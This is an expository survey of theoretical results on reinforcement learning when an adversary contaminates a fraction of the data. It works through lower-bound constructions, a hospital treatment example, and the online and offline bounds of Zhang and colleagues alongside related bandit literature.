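# Unavoidable policy error when a fraction of reinforcement learning data is contaminated

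## Policies, contaminated data and the error that more data cannot remove

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with choosing actions. An algorithm uses records of situations, the actions taken in them and the rewards that followed to learn a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Most of the theory assumes that the records are genuine, but a smaller body of theory assumes that an adversary can falsify a fraction ε of them.

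A hospital might have two treatments for one illness. The standard treatment is known to cure half of patients. For the newer one, the hospital has a file of 10,000 outcomes, a tenth of which somebody invented. If the file shows 5,000 recoveries, the newer treatment may have cured 5,000 of the 9,000 real patients, if all the invented records are failures, or only 4,000, if they are all recoveries. The hospital cannot tell these cases apart from the file, and a file a hundred times as long would not help if a tenth of it were still invented. The hospital must therefore choose without knowing which treatment is better, and even the best way of choosing loses, in the worst case, an average of one recovery for every 36 patients.

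### Tasks, policies and suboptimality

The hospital makes one decision per patient, but most reinforcement learning tasks run over many steps. These tasks are usually described as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which have a set of states and a set of actions. Taking action a in state s produces a random reward and a random next state, whose probabilities depend only on s and a. In an episodic task, each run starts from a random first state and stops after H steps, where H is the horizon. The return is the sum of the rewards in the run. Other papers let the run continue forever and weight the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount γ is below 1. These weights sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which corresponds to H, so a discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps.

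Write V(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The suboptimality of a learned policy π̂ is

V(π*) − V(π̂),

where π* is the best policy. When the data do not cover what the best policy would do, it can make more sense to put some other named policy in the place of π*, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues do in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The hospital's problem is an MDP with a single state, two actions and H = 1.

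An online learner acts in the task over many episodes and uses the results so far to choose what to try next. An offline learner must produce a policy from a fixed dataset, collected by another policy, without trying any actions itself. Offline learning is appealing in medicine and driving, where experiments can kill people. But an offline learner has fewer defenses against an adversary, because it can't collect more data when the records of an action look unreliable. An online learner can do so by taking that action more often.

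### What the adversary may change

"A fraction ε of the data is false" has at least two precise meanings. In the contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s, each record comes from the genuine distribution P with probability 1−ε, and with probability ε from a distribution N of the adversary's choosing. The learner therefore sees draws from the mixture

(1−ε)P + εN.

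In the replacement model, an adversary inspects a sample of n genuine records, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary records in their place. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls this strong contamination. Terms vary between papers, so it helps to check each definition. For example, the offline paper by Zhang and colleagues mentions Huber's model by name but uses the replacement model.

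*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) separates two advantages that the replacing adversary has over Huber's: seeing the data first, and being able to remove genuine records as well as add false ones. Seeing the data first hardly matters in the simplest problem, which is to tell which of two known distributions produced the data. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) study how many samples this takes. An adversary who sees the data first and controls a fraction ε makes the problem no harder, up to a constant factor in the number of samples, than a blind adversary who controls a fraction (1+δ)ε, for any fixed δ > 0. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) contains a similar result for Huber's model.

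An adversary who can remove data as well as add it can be stronger than one who can only add it. An adversary who may shift the data distribution by up to ε in total variation distance can do both. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one event. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that such an adversary is no stronger than a Huber adversary with 2ε, again up to a constant factor in the number of samples, and that the factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general. These results assume independent samples from a fixed distribution. They would need a separate proof for online tasks, where a false next state changes what the learner does and therefore what data arrive later.

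A smaller mismatch is in the number of false records. This number is random in Huber's model, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30 for 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, while the replacement model caps it. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) compares Huber's model with a version that allows at most εn false records, and shows that a lower bound for the random count implies one for the capped count, with ε changed by a constant factor.

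The unit in which contamination is counted matters far more than any of this. Consider a dataset of 1,000 episodes of 50 steps each, or 50,000 transitions (each a state, the action taken in it, the reward and the next state), with ε = 2%. If the unit is the episode, the adversary can falsify 20 episodes, and the other 980 remain clean. If the unit is the transition, the adversary can falsify 1,000 transitions, enough to put one in every episode and leave none fully reliable. Even a Huber adversary, which cannot choose which transitions to corrupt, leaves a 50-step episode wholly clean with probability only 0.98^50, or about 36%.

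The offline paper by Zhang and colleagues counts corrupted transitions, and the adversary may rewrite all four entries of a transition, including the state and the action. The same group's online paper, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, counts corrupted episodes. It needs a new definition because the offline one doesn't specify who acts when or what each party knows. In the online definition, the adversary knows the task, the learning algorithm and the whole history. At each step it sees the state, the action, the true reward and the true next state, and may replace the reward and the next state with anything, provided it does so in at most εK of K episodes. Other work counts trajectories, which are stored records of complete episodes, or preference labels, in which a person states which of two trajectories is better.

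If episodes have equal length, falsifying a share ε of the trajectories alters at most a share ε of the transitions. An algorithm that withstands contamination of a share ε of the transitions therefore also withstands contamination of a share ε of the trajectories, other things being equal. The reverse does not hold, because contaminated transitions can be spread across many trajectories. In the example above, an algorithm would need to withstand contamination of a share 50ε of the trajectories to guarantee that it withstands contamination of a share ε of the transitions.

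### Sampling error and the floor

With N records of the newer treatment in the hospital's file, chance alone moves the share of recoveries by about 1/(2√N) from its long-run value, which is five percentage points at N = 100 and half a point at N = 10,000. This sampling error shrinks as N grows. Contamination adds an error that more data do not reduce. However many records the file holds, a long-run share of one half is consistent with any true recovery rate between 4/9 and 5/9, a range of 5.6 points either side of one half. The two errors are equal at N = 81, and beyond that the contamination error is larger.

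Error bounds in this field tend to have two parts, one that shrinks with more data and one that depends on the contaminated fraction ε. When the data cover the task well, Zhang and colleagues' offline paper bounds its algorithm's suboptimality by a term that falls like 1/√N plus a term proportional to ε, which they call an "unimprovable" gap. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that the smallest achievable squared error for a p × p covariance matrix is of the order of the larger of p/n and ε². The p/n term is the error rate for n clean observations, and the ε² term comes from contamination.

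The unavoidable error goes to zero only if ε does. A fixed number of false records, say 500, is half of a file of 1,000 but only 0.05% of a file of a million. Some of the literature on online reinforcement learning measures corruption as a total budget C over T episodes, so ε = C/T when the budget counts corrupted episodes. If C grows more slowly than T, the unavoidable error that a constant ε would cause disappears in the limit.

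An algorithm's worst-case loss is its largest expected suboptimality over all tasks and adversaries. For constant ε, the floor is the smallest worst-case loss that any algorithm can achieve, in the limit of infinite data.

Researchers rarely compute the floor exactly. A lower bound L means that for every algorithm, some task and some adversary make the loss at least L, though the same algorithm may still do well on most tasks. An upper bound U means that one particular algorithm has a loss of at most U on every task in the class, against every permitted adversary. The floor lies between L and U. If the two differ by more than a constant factor, either the impossibility proof is too weak or the algorithm is not good enough, and the bounds alone don't show which.

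In mean estimation, the lower and upper bounds on error can be of the same order. For the mean of a bell curve with known spread, Diakonikolas and Kane show that no estimator can have an error below the order of ε, and that in one dimension the median of the data achieves that order. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error as large as the order of ε√d. Combining one-dimensional medians over an exponentially large set of directions keeps the error at order ε, but the running time grows exponentially in d. This upper bound therefore establishes how accurate an estimate the data permit, but not whether a computer can find one that accurate in reasonable time.

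### The two-point argument

Nearly every lower bound of this kind uses the same argument. Suppose two tasks produce exactly the same distribution of contaminated data, and no policy is good in both, meaning that every policy's suboptimality in task 1 plus its suboptimality in task 2 is at least g. An algorithm maps data to policies, possibly at random, so the policy it returns has the same distribution in both tasks. Its expected suboptimalities in the two tasks therefore add up to at least g, and at least one of them is g/2 or more, regardless of the amount of data.

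The proof needs both suppositions. The two tasks must be similar enough for the adversary to hide the difference between them, but different enough that no single policy is best for both. If they shared a best policy, confusing them would cause no policy error, however badly the learner misjudged the rewards.

How close is close enough? Let P and Q be the distributions of genuine data in the two tasks, and let t be their total variation distance. Under the Huber model the adversary can make them look identical exactly when

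t ≤ ε/(1−ε).

One half of the proof shows that larger distances defeat the adversary. If the contaminated distributions agree, there are noise distributions N₁ and N₂ with

(1−ε)P + εN₁ = (1−ε)Q + εN₂.

If P gives an event t more probability than Q does, the equation for that event becomes (1−ε)t = ε(N₂ − N₁), where N₁ and N₂ are the probabilities that the noise distributions give it. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so (1−ε)t ≤ ε, which is the condition.

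For the other half of the proof, the adversary constructs the noise as in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*. It adds false data where Q exceeds P in task 1 and where P exceeds Q in task 2, in proportion to the excess. In both tasks, the density of the combined data is then (1−ε) times the larger of P and Q at every point. The larger of P and Q has total mass 1 + t, so the combined data have mass (1−ε)(1+t), which equals 1 when t = ε/(1−ε). If t is smaller, the adversary has some false data left over and gives them the same distribution in both tasks. The contaminated data therefore have the same distribution in both tasks, which completes the proof.

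Under the replacement model, if both tasks can be contaminated, the limit on t is 2ε. The adversary makes the data from both tasks look as if they came from (P+Q)/2, which is at distance t/2 from each of P and Q. This requires altering a share t/2 of the records on average, so if t < 2ε, the adversary almost surely stays within budget once the dataset is large. If t > 2ε, consider again the event whose probabilities under P and Q differ by t. Replacing a share ε of the records changes the event's observed frequency by at most ε in either task, so with enough data the two frequencies remain different and the learner can tell the tasks apart. If one task must be clean, the adversary has to shift the other task's data by the full distance t, and the limit drops to ε.

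At the limit, the number of records the adversary needs to alter equals the budget on average but can exceed it. The online paper by Zhang and colleagues handles this by using the fact that a coin-flip count is at or below its mean, rounded up, at least half the time. The adversary therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/2. When it does, the learner cannot tell the two tasks apart and picks the wrong policy in one of them with probability at least 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities gives the "probability of at least 1/4" in the theorems on reinforcement learning.

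For ε = 0.1, the limits are 1/9 under Huber contamination and 1/5 under replacement. At ε = 1/2, both limits reach 1, the maximum distance, and the data no longer constrain the answer.

### One uncertain action

In the hospital example, a recovery counts as a reward of 1 and a failure as 0. The standard treatment has an expected reward of 1/2 per patient. The newer one has an expected reward of 1/2 + Δ/2 in the good task and 1/2 − Δ/2 in the bad task. The total variation distance between the newer treatment's outcomes in the two tasks is the difference in recovery rates, Δ. A tenth of the newer treatment's records are false, so under the Huber model the adversary can make the data from the two tasks indistinguishable for every Δ up to 1/9.

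The false records that do it are easy to write down. In the good task the adversary lets them show recoveries at the rate 1/2 − 4.5Δ, and in the bad task at the rate 1/2 + 4.5Δ. The file then shows one half in both:

0.9(1/2 + Δ/2) + 0.1(1/2 − 4.5Δ) = 1/2,

and likewise with the signs reversed. At Δ = 1/9 the false records are all failures in the good task and all recoveries in the bad one, which is the case of 5,000 or 4,000 cures among 9,000 real patients. Beyond 1/9 the adversary runs out of room. With Δ = 0.2 the good treatment shows a recovery rate of at least 54% whatever the false records contain, the bad one shows at most 46%, and a long enough file gives the answer away.

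A wrong choice loses Δ/2 per patient in either task, whether the hospital forgoes a better treatment or adopts a worse one. At Δ = 1/9, this loss is 1/18. Randomising can halve the worst-case loss. If the hospital gives the newer treatment with probability p, it loses on average (1−p)Δ/2 per patient in the good task and pΔ/2 in the bad one. These losses add up to Δ/2 for any p, so the larger is at least Δ/4. Choosing p = 1/2 achieves this minimum, which is 1/36 at Δ = 1/9.

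No other pair of tasks can raise the bound here, because an explicit rule achieves it. Let f be the share of recoveries in a very long file. The true rate lies between (f − 0.1)/0.9 and f/0.9, an interval of width 1/9. The hospital gives the newer treatment with probability 10f − 4.5, replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it exceeds 1. If the top of the interval lies u above one half and the bottom lies v below it, the loss is at most 9uv at either end. Since u + v = 1/9, this never exceeds 1/36. The floor for this problem under the Huber model is therefore exactly 1/36, or 1/18 if the hospital must give every patient the same treatment.

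Under replacement, the adversary can hide a Δ of 0.2 by turning 1,000 of 6,000 recoveries into failures or 1,000 of 6,000 failures into recoveries. The corresponding losses are 0.1 for a wrong choice and 0.05 with randomising, nearly double the Huber figures. These figures assume that the contaminated tenth is a tenth of the newer treatment's own records. If the file covered many treatments and the adversary could put all the false records in the one with the fewest entries, the false share for that treatment would be far above a tenth. This is why floors can grow with the feature dimension d as well as with the horizon H.

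## Online learning when an adversary controls a share of the episodes

A hospital that is still treating patients can control how much data it collects on each treatment by choosing how many patients receive it. An adversary who watches those choices can put false records where they do the most damage. In their paper on online learning, Zhang and colleagues allow for this by letting the adversary act after seeing the learner's action and the genuine outcome. The adversary can corrupt at most εK episodes, but can interfere at every step of those episodes.

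In most earlier models, the adversary had to fix an episode's rewards or transitions before the episode began. A learner can partly defend itself against such an adversary by choosing actions at random, because the adversary doesn't know which action's record it will falsify. Randomising doesn't provide this protection when the adversary moves after the learner has acted.

### One early transition that decides the episode

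Theorem 3.1 of the paper is a lower bound. For every algorithm, there is a task on which it has at least a 1/4 probability of failing to find a policy within ε/(2(1−γ)) of the best one, however many episodes it runs.

The proof uses only three states and two actions. From the start state, each action can lead to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or a bad state, which gives a reward of 0. The learner never leaves the state it lands in, so only the first choice matters. The second action reaches the good state with probability 1/2 in both tasks. The first action reaches it with probability (1−ε)/2 in task 1 and (1+ε)/2 in task 2, so the second action is best in task 1 and the first is best in task 2.

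With ε = 0.02, the first action succeeds 49% of the time in task 1 and 51% of the time in task 2. The adversary does nothing in task 2. In task 1, when the learner takes the first action and lands in the bad state, the adversary substitutes the good state with probability 2ε/(1+ε), or about 3.9%. This changes the outcome in 2% of the episodes in which the learner takes the first action, raising the observed success rate from 49% to 51%. As long as the budget lasts, data from the two tasks look the same, and the two-point argument applies.

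A wrong choice lowers the probability of reaching the good state by ε/2, here one percentage point. The factor 1/(1−γ) comes from what that state is worth. One transition decides the rewards of all later steps, so by falsifying it the adversary misleads the learner about a whole episode's reward. With γ = 0.95 that reward is 20, and the loss is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. In a task with one-step episodes, the same contamination would cost 0.01 out of a maximum of 1. Relative to the maximum return, the two losses are equal. (Strictly, the good state starts paying one step after the choice, so it is worth 19 at the start and the loss is 0.19. The theorem leaves out this factor of γ.)

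The adversary does nothing in task 2, so the construction doesn't use its full power. If it acts in both tasks, it can make success rates of just over 48% and just under 52% both look like 50%. A wrong choice then results in a loss of about 0.38, and a learner who randomises still loses about 0.19 on average in one of the tasks. Theorem 3.1 by itself implies an average loss of only 0.05, because it guarantees a loss of 0.2 with probability 1/4.

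### Three algorithms and what they assume

Zhang and colleagues give three upper bounds to compare with this. All assume that, for every policy, the expected return after taking an action in a state is a linear function of d known features, with a weight vector of length at most W. Tabular and linear MDPs satisfy this assumption.

Natural policy gradient (NPG) is a standard algorithm that nobody designed to resist contamination. It repeatedly runs its current policy, estimates how much return follows each action, and shifts probability towards the actions with the higher estimates. If the false rewards stay between 0 and 1, its suboptimality is at most of the order of

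W √(Aκε/(1−γ)³),

where A is the number of actions and κ is the relative condition number. For κ to be finite, the learner must be able to start episodes from a distribution that already covers the situations the best policy visits. This is a strong assumption, because it hands the learner much of what exploration would otherwise have to find. In a table W usually grows with the number of states, and a separate analysis replaces the bound with √(Aκε/(1−γ)⁵), which has no such growth.

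Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) replaces the estimation step in NPG with one that discards suspicious data. It tolerates false rewards of any size, but its bound grows as ε^(1/4), and it needs the same exploratory start distribution. Neither NPG nor FPG requires ε as an input.

The third algorithm does not need the start distribution and explores for itself. It keeps a collection of past policies, called a "policy cover", and gives the learner a bonus for visiting feature directions that these policies have rarely reached. Its bound is d²ε^(1/7) when false rewards are bounded and the algorithm's settings depend on ε. In the analysis, reaching accuracy α requires a cover of about d/α³ policies, and the damage from contamination grows with the square of that number, as d²ε/α⁶. The exponent 1/7 comes from choosing α so that ε/α⁶ equals α.

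These formulas describe how the loss shrinks as ε goes to zero, but they give little information about contamination levels that anyone would meet. For the earlier values γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, with two actions, κ = 1 and all hidden constants set to 1, the tabular NPG bound is 358 in a task whose maximum return is 20. It drops below 20 only when the adversary controls fewer than one episode in 16,000. The policy-cover bound is even worse, since with ten features d²ε^(1/7) is below 1 only for ε under 10⁻¹⁴. Zhang and colleagues remark that this bound becomes vacuous once d reaches the order of ε^(−2/3), but by their formula this happens at the order of ε^(−1/14), a far smaller dimension.

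### Where the power of ε goes

The upper bound for NPG is of order √ε, while the lower bound is linear in ε, because of how the proof handles error in the regression that estimates returns. In each iteration, NPG fits a linear function to the returns of M episodes by least squares. With bounded false rewards and large M, the mean squared error of the fitted returns is at most of order ε. But the policy's suboptimality depends on the typical error, which the proof bounds by the square root of the mean squared error, giving √ε.

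In the tabular setting, bounding the average error by the root mean squared error is looser than necessary. Suppose one state-action pair occurs in 1% of the episodes and the adversary falsifies all of them. The estimate for that pair is then wrong by 1, say, and every other estimate is right. The average error and the mean squared error are both 0.01, but the root mean squared error is 0.1, so the proof uses a value ten times the actual average error.

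With general features, least squares can be that bad. Suppose the only feature equals 0.1 in every genuine episode, and the genuine returns are all 0. The adversary falsifies one of 100 episodes, reporting a feature of 1 and a return of 1. The least-squares slope is then 1/(99 × 0.01 + 1), or about 0.5, so the predicted return for genuine episodes is about 0.05. A plain average of the returns would have moved by only 0.01. The false episode has so much influence because its feature is ten times as large as the others. In general, this attack moves predictions by about √ε/2.

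The same weakness affects bandits, which are tasks with one decision per episode. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, examine OFUL, a standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits that builds a confidence region around the least-squares estimate. They prove that even if OFUL knows the corruption budget C and widens the region to allow for it, the algorithm can still lose at least the order of √(CT) over T rounds. With C = εT, that is √ε per round. This bound applies to one family of algorithms, and He and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, avoid it by using a different regression. They give less weight to observations in directions where the estimate is still uncertain, which makes the loss from corruption linear in C.

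A second square root enters FPG's error through its regression, which uses a filter called SEVER. SEVER fits the data, computes how strongly each point pulls on the fit, finds the direction in which these pulls vary most, removes points with extreme pulls in that direction, and repeats until the variation is small. The genuine rewards have limited variance but no bound, so some genuine points also pull strongly. A false point can therefore pull about 1/√ε times as strongly as a typical genuine one while the total variation stays small enough to pass the filter. A fraction ε of such points shifts the average pull by ε × 1/√ε = √ε. The mean squared error is then of order √ε instead of ε, and its square root is of order ε^(1/4).

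### The MuJoCo experiments

Zhang and colleagues also tested FPG on six tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which virtual bodies learn to walk or run. They built FPG on TRPO, a widely used relative of NPG with neural networks. They compared it with plain TRPO at ε = 0.01, using three random seeds. In corrupted episodes, the attack reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by δ. For each algorithm, they used the most damaging of seven δ values from 1 to 64.

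Plain TRPO failed completely under attack in all six tasks, and its performance was always worst at δ = 64. FPG under attack did about as well as TRPO does on clean data. At δ = 100, the simulated half-cheetah learned to run backward with TRPO but still learned to run forward with FPG. On the hardest task, Humanoid, TRPO withstood δ = 1, 2 and 4, which fits the theorem that NPG tolerates bounded false rewards. FPG's filter caught a larger share of the false data as δ grew.

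The experiments show that TRPO is vulnerable, since one successful attack is enough. For FPG, they show only that seven attacks of one kind fail, which is much weaker than a worst-case guarantee. Huge negative rewards are about the easiest false data to filter out, whereas the adversary in the proof of Theorem 3.1 never changes the size of a reward, and its false episodes look exactly like genuine ones.

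The tests also could not reliably have revealed the floor. They used γ = 0.995, so for ε = 0.01 the theorem's loss is 1 out of a maximum of 200 if rewards are at most 1 per step. Three seeds are unlikely to expose a difference of half a percent, and a learning curve that looks like the one from clean data is compatible with any of the exponents above. The tested algorithm also differs in practice from the analysed one, because its filter needs an upper bound on ε and by default discards a fraction 2ε of the data.

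### Whether the floor grows with the number of choices

The lower bound in Theorem 3.1 does not depend on the dimension d. In their offline paper, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to d for fixed datasets and contrast it with the best online lower bound known at the time. However, a dimension-free lower bound doesn't show that online learners can avoid error that grows with d, because their unavoidable error may be larger than the bound.

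An adversary who moves after the action can hide a difference between actions that is much larger than ε, the fraction of episodes it corrupts. Suppose a hospital has 100 treatments and 100,000 patients, and the adversary may falsify 100 records, so ε = 0.1%. Ninety-nine of the treatments cure 50% of patients, and one cures 60%. Whenever the hospital uses the better treatment, the adversary turns just enough recoveries into failures to make its cure rate look like 50%, which takes one false record for every ten patients. Because all the treatments then look alike, the hospital has no reason to give the better one to more than the average of 1,000 patients. Hiding the difference over those patients takes about 100 false records, which is all the adversary is allowed.

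In general, the adversary can hide an advantage Δ as long as ΔK/A is at most about εK, so Δ can be on the order of Aε. A learner may favour some treatments, but it can't favour all of them, and the adversary wins with constant probability if the better treatment is one the learner neglects. Allowing for these preferences changes the floor by only a constant factor.

States add to the number of options in the same way. Suppose each episode begins with a series of two-way choices that lead to one of S end states. The learner has to try each end state, so the floor grows in proportion to Sε even with only two actions. Zhang and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could have a dimension-free guarantee without an exploratory start distribution. This construction rules that out in the worst case for their adversary. It is consistent with their NPG bound because κ accounts for the factor of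 S. If episodes start in an end state chosen uniformly at random, an optimal policy that visits only one of the S end states has a κ of about S.

*On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar argument about regret, the total suboptimality of all the policies a learner uses while it learns. If the learner takes some action fewer than C times, an adversary who can corrupt C episodes could have falsified every record of that action. The learner then can't rule out that the action is the best one, and may lose a constant amount in each of the K episodes. If the learner instead takes each of the A actions at least C times, it makes about CA inferior choices. Either way, the regret is at least of order CA, provided K ≥ 2CA. With C = εK, that is of order Aε per episode.

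An adversary is much weaker here if it must choose which episodes to corrupt before seeing the actions. If the hospital assigns treatments at random and the adversary chooses its 100 patients before the draw, about one of the 1,000 records for each treatment will be false, which can shift that treatment's estimated recovery rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The contaminated share of each treatment's data stays near ε regardless of the number of treatments, so the unavoidable error for such tasks is of order ε, with no factor of A.

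The same holds when chance decides which records are false. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) studies a learner who tries k actions, or arms, to find the one with the highest median reward, when each trial is contaminated with probability ε. It uses the median because false rewards can be arbitrarily large. In a survey of salaries between zero and a million dollars, contaminating a tenth of the answers can move the mean by about 100,000 dollars, but how far it can move the median depends on how spread out the genuine salaries are near the middle. With ε = 0.1, the observed median must lie between the 4/9 and 5/9 quantiles of the genuine distribution, the same fractions that bounded the true recovery rate in the hospital's file.

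Each arm i therefore has an unavoidable uncertainty U_i, typically of order ε, that does not depend on the number of arms k. The learner can be sure of finding the best arm only if that arm's median exceeds every other arm's by more than the sum of the two arms' uncertainties. Altschuler and colleagues call the difference in medians minus this sum the effective gap, and show that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the effective gaps. More arms also require more samples.

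Their strongest adversary, which they call malicious, sees all the genuine rewards and can make contamination more likely for some values than for others. It still has to contaminate each arm's trials with overall probability ε, so it can't concentrate contamination on an arm that the learner rarely tries. This restriction, more than any limit on what the adversary knows, is why the error floor doesn't depend on k. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) extends the study of Huber contamination to contextual bandits, where the learner sees a description of the situation before it chooses.

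Even this milder contamination breaks median elimination and several faster methods. Without contamination, they can safely drop the best arm if a nearly equal one remains, but with it, each such replacement adds uncertainty and the errors accumulate. Successive elimination, which keeps trying all remaining arms and drops those clearly worse than the current best, works almost unchanged.

### Corruption budgets converted to ε

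A larger literature bounds regret over T episodes in terms of a corruption budget C. If the learner ends by picking one of its T policies uniformly at random, the expected suboptimality of that policy is the regret divided by T. Dividing by T turns a √T term into 1/√T, which vanishes as T grows, and turns a C term into ε if C = εT. After this conversion, some bounds are useless for constant ε and others are stronger than the three bounds above.

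*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantees when both rewards and transitions can be corrupted. Its tabular bound multiplies C by √T, so when C = εT for constant ε, the bound on loss per episode grows as ε√T. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) made the corruption term additive, but its bound still includes a C² term, which adds ε²T per episode and so also grows with T.

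Wu and colleagues then proved a regret bound of √(SAK) + S²A + CSA for the tabular setting, with a matching lower bound, against an adversary who moves after the learner acts. Dividing by K leaves only SAε when K is large. This is linear in ε, so in the tabular setting the √ε in the NPG bound is avoidable and comes from the algorithm or its analysis. The result assumes that the learner knows C. It also assumes that the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1, a condition specified in Zhengguang Zhang's 2021 lecture slides on the paper. If each of the H steps can give a reward of 1, the loss is H times as large.

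In the published abstract of *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021), C is the number of corrupted episodes, while in the slides by Wu and colleagues it is the number of corrupted time steps. With the second definition, an adversary who rewrites whole episodes could make C as large as HεK, which would add another factor of H to the upper bound.

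| Result | Setting and adversary | Corruption term in the regret | Loss per episode at constant ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Tables; adversary commits before each episode | C√T | grows with T |
| Wu and colleagues | Tables; adversary moves after the action; C known | CSA | SAε |
| Wei and colleagues | Tables; C unknown | C | ε, times factors for the size of the task |
| He and colleagues | Linear contextual bandits; false rewards only | dC | dε |

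Wu and colleagues prove that if the learner doesn't know C, no algorithm can have regret of order √K + C against their adversary. On clean data, regret of √K allows only about √K trials of actions that look clearly inferior. An adversary that can corrupt that many episodes can falsify all of these trials, so the learner never discovers that one of the actions is in fact the best. An adversary that controls any constant fraction ε of the episodes can eventually do this, since εK grows faster than √K. NPG and FPG don't need to know ε because they aim for a fixed accuracy and keep sampling from the exploratory start distribution, which takes extra episodes that a √K learner avoids.

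Wei and colleagues achieve regret of order √T + C for tabular MDPs without knowing C, so their guarantee can only hold against a weaker adversary. For linear MDPs, their computationally efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1+C)T), or √ε per episode. Their other algorithm achieves √T + C but is computationally inefficient.

The definition of C can also obscure how regret depends on ε. He and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm's regret is linear in a quantity that can be √K times as large as the usual C. Their own bound, d√K + dC, uses the usual definition. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) treats this rate as optimal and extends the corruption model to heavy-tailed noise. The right power of d is less clear for an adversary whose budget doesn't depend on the learner's action. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024)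 shows that such an adversary does less damage in linear bandits than one whose corruption depends on the action, but leaves the exact rate open when the available actions change from round to round.

To prove its lower bound, *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) repeats the many-action construction at each of H stages. It treats the stages as separate bandit problems, each with d actions, and counts the regret over the first dC/2 visits to each.

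Recent work beyond tabular and linear models still finds error that scales with the square root of ε. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) obtains regret of order √(TD(C + log|F|)) for contextual bandits with corrupted rewards and a general class F of reward functions, where D measures the complexity of the problem. At constant ε this is √(Dε) per round, the same power of ε as for NPG.

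## A fixed dataset: why the floor grows with dimension and horizon

In any fixed dataset, some action has the fewest records. If an adversary puts all its false records on that action, it can contaminate that action's data far more heavily than the dataset as a whole. An offline learner can't respond by taking the action again.

The offline paper by Zhang and colleagues contains a lower bound for linear MDPs based on this idea. In a linear MDP, each pair of a state s and an action a has a known vector φ(s,a) of d features, with length at most 1. Expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features, with unknown weights. In a table of S states and A actions, φ(s,a) has a 1 in the position for its own pair and 0 everywhere else, so d = SA.

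The dataset consists of N separate transitions. For each one, the experimenter draws a state-action pair from a fixed distribution ν and records the reward and the next state. Contamination follows the replacement model, applied to individual transitions. Theorem 3.1 of the offline paper shows that, for every algorithm, there is a task on which its suboptimality is at least of order dHε with probability at least 1/4, however large N is. This holds even if the adversary changes only rewards. It also holds if the learner chose ν, provided it did so before knowing anything about the task.

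### One state and twenty actions

Suppose a task has one state, 20 actions and a horizon of 20, and the adversary controls 1% of 100,000 transitions. Under any sampling distribution, some action a′ is expected to appear in at most 1/20 of the transitions, or 5,000. Let b be any other action.

Rewards are 0 or 1. In task 1, action b gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and every other action gives 0. Task 2 is the same except that a′ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. The best policy in task 1 takes b at every step and has an average total reward of 20 × 0.1 = 2, while the best policy in task 2 takes a′ at every step and averages 4.

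In task 2, about 1,000 of the 5,000 records of a′ show a reward. The adversary can falsify 1,000 records, so it changes all of these rewards to 0. The dataset now looks as if it came from task 1, and the learner has to act without knowing which task it is in. If it takes a′ on a fraction q of the steps and b on the rest, it loses 2q in task 1 and 2(1−q) in task 2. The larger loss is at least 1, which equals dHε/4.

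Mixing the two actions helps less than this suggests. If the experimenter sampled the actions uniformly, the adversary could have erased the rewards of any one of the 19 actions other than b. No learner can earn more than 2 on average over these 19 versions of task 2, while the best policy earns 4 in each, so every learner loses at least 2 in at least one version. Zhang and colleagues compare only two tasks, so their proof misses this extra factor of 2.

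The factor d arises because the dataset contains few records of a′. By controlling 1% of the dataset, the adversary can falsify 20% of those records and so hide a difference of 0.2 in the reward of a′. The factor H arises because a policy that is wrong about a′ makes the same mistake at all 20 steps. In the online lower bound, the horizon factor came instead from a single early transition that decided the rest of the episode.

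With 100 actions, a′ would have at most 1% of the records, and the adversary could rewrite all of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust learning is impossible in the worst case once d is of order 1/ε. In this example 50 actions are already enough, because the adversary then controls half of the records of a′ and can make an action that always yields a reward and one that never does both appear to yield a reward half the time.

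### The general proof

With many states, the proof needs a task in which a policy can reach any state quickly and then stay there to collect rewards. Zhang and colleagues use a tree, with each episode starting at the top. In every state above the bottom level, half of the A actions lead to different child states and the other half are self-loops, which leave the policy where it is. At the bottom, every action is a self-loop. Each level has A/2 times as many states as the level above it, so if S is at most (A/2)^(H/2), a policy can reach any state in about H/2 steps and has about H/2 steps left.

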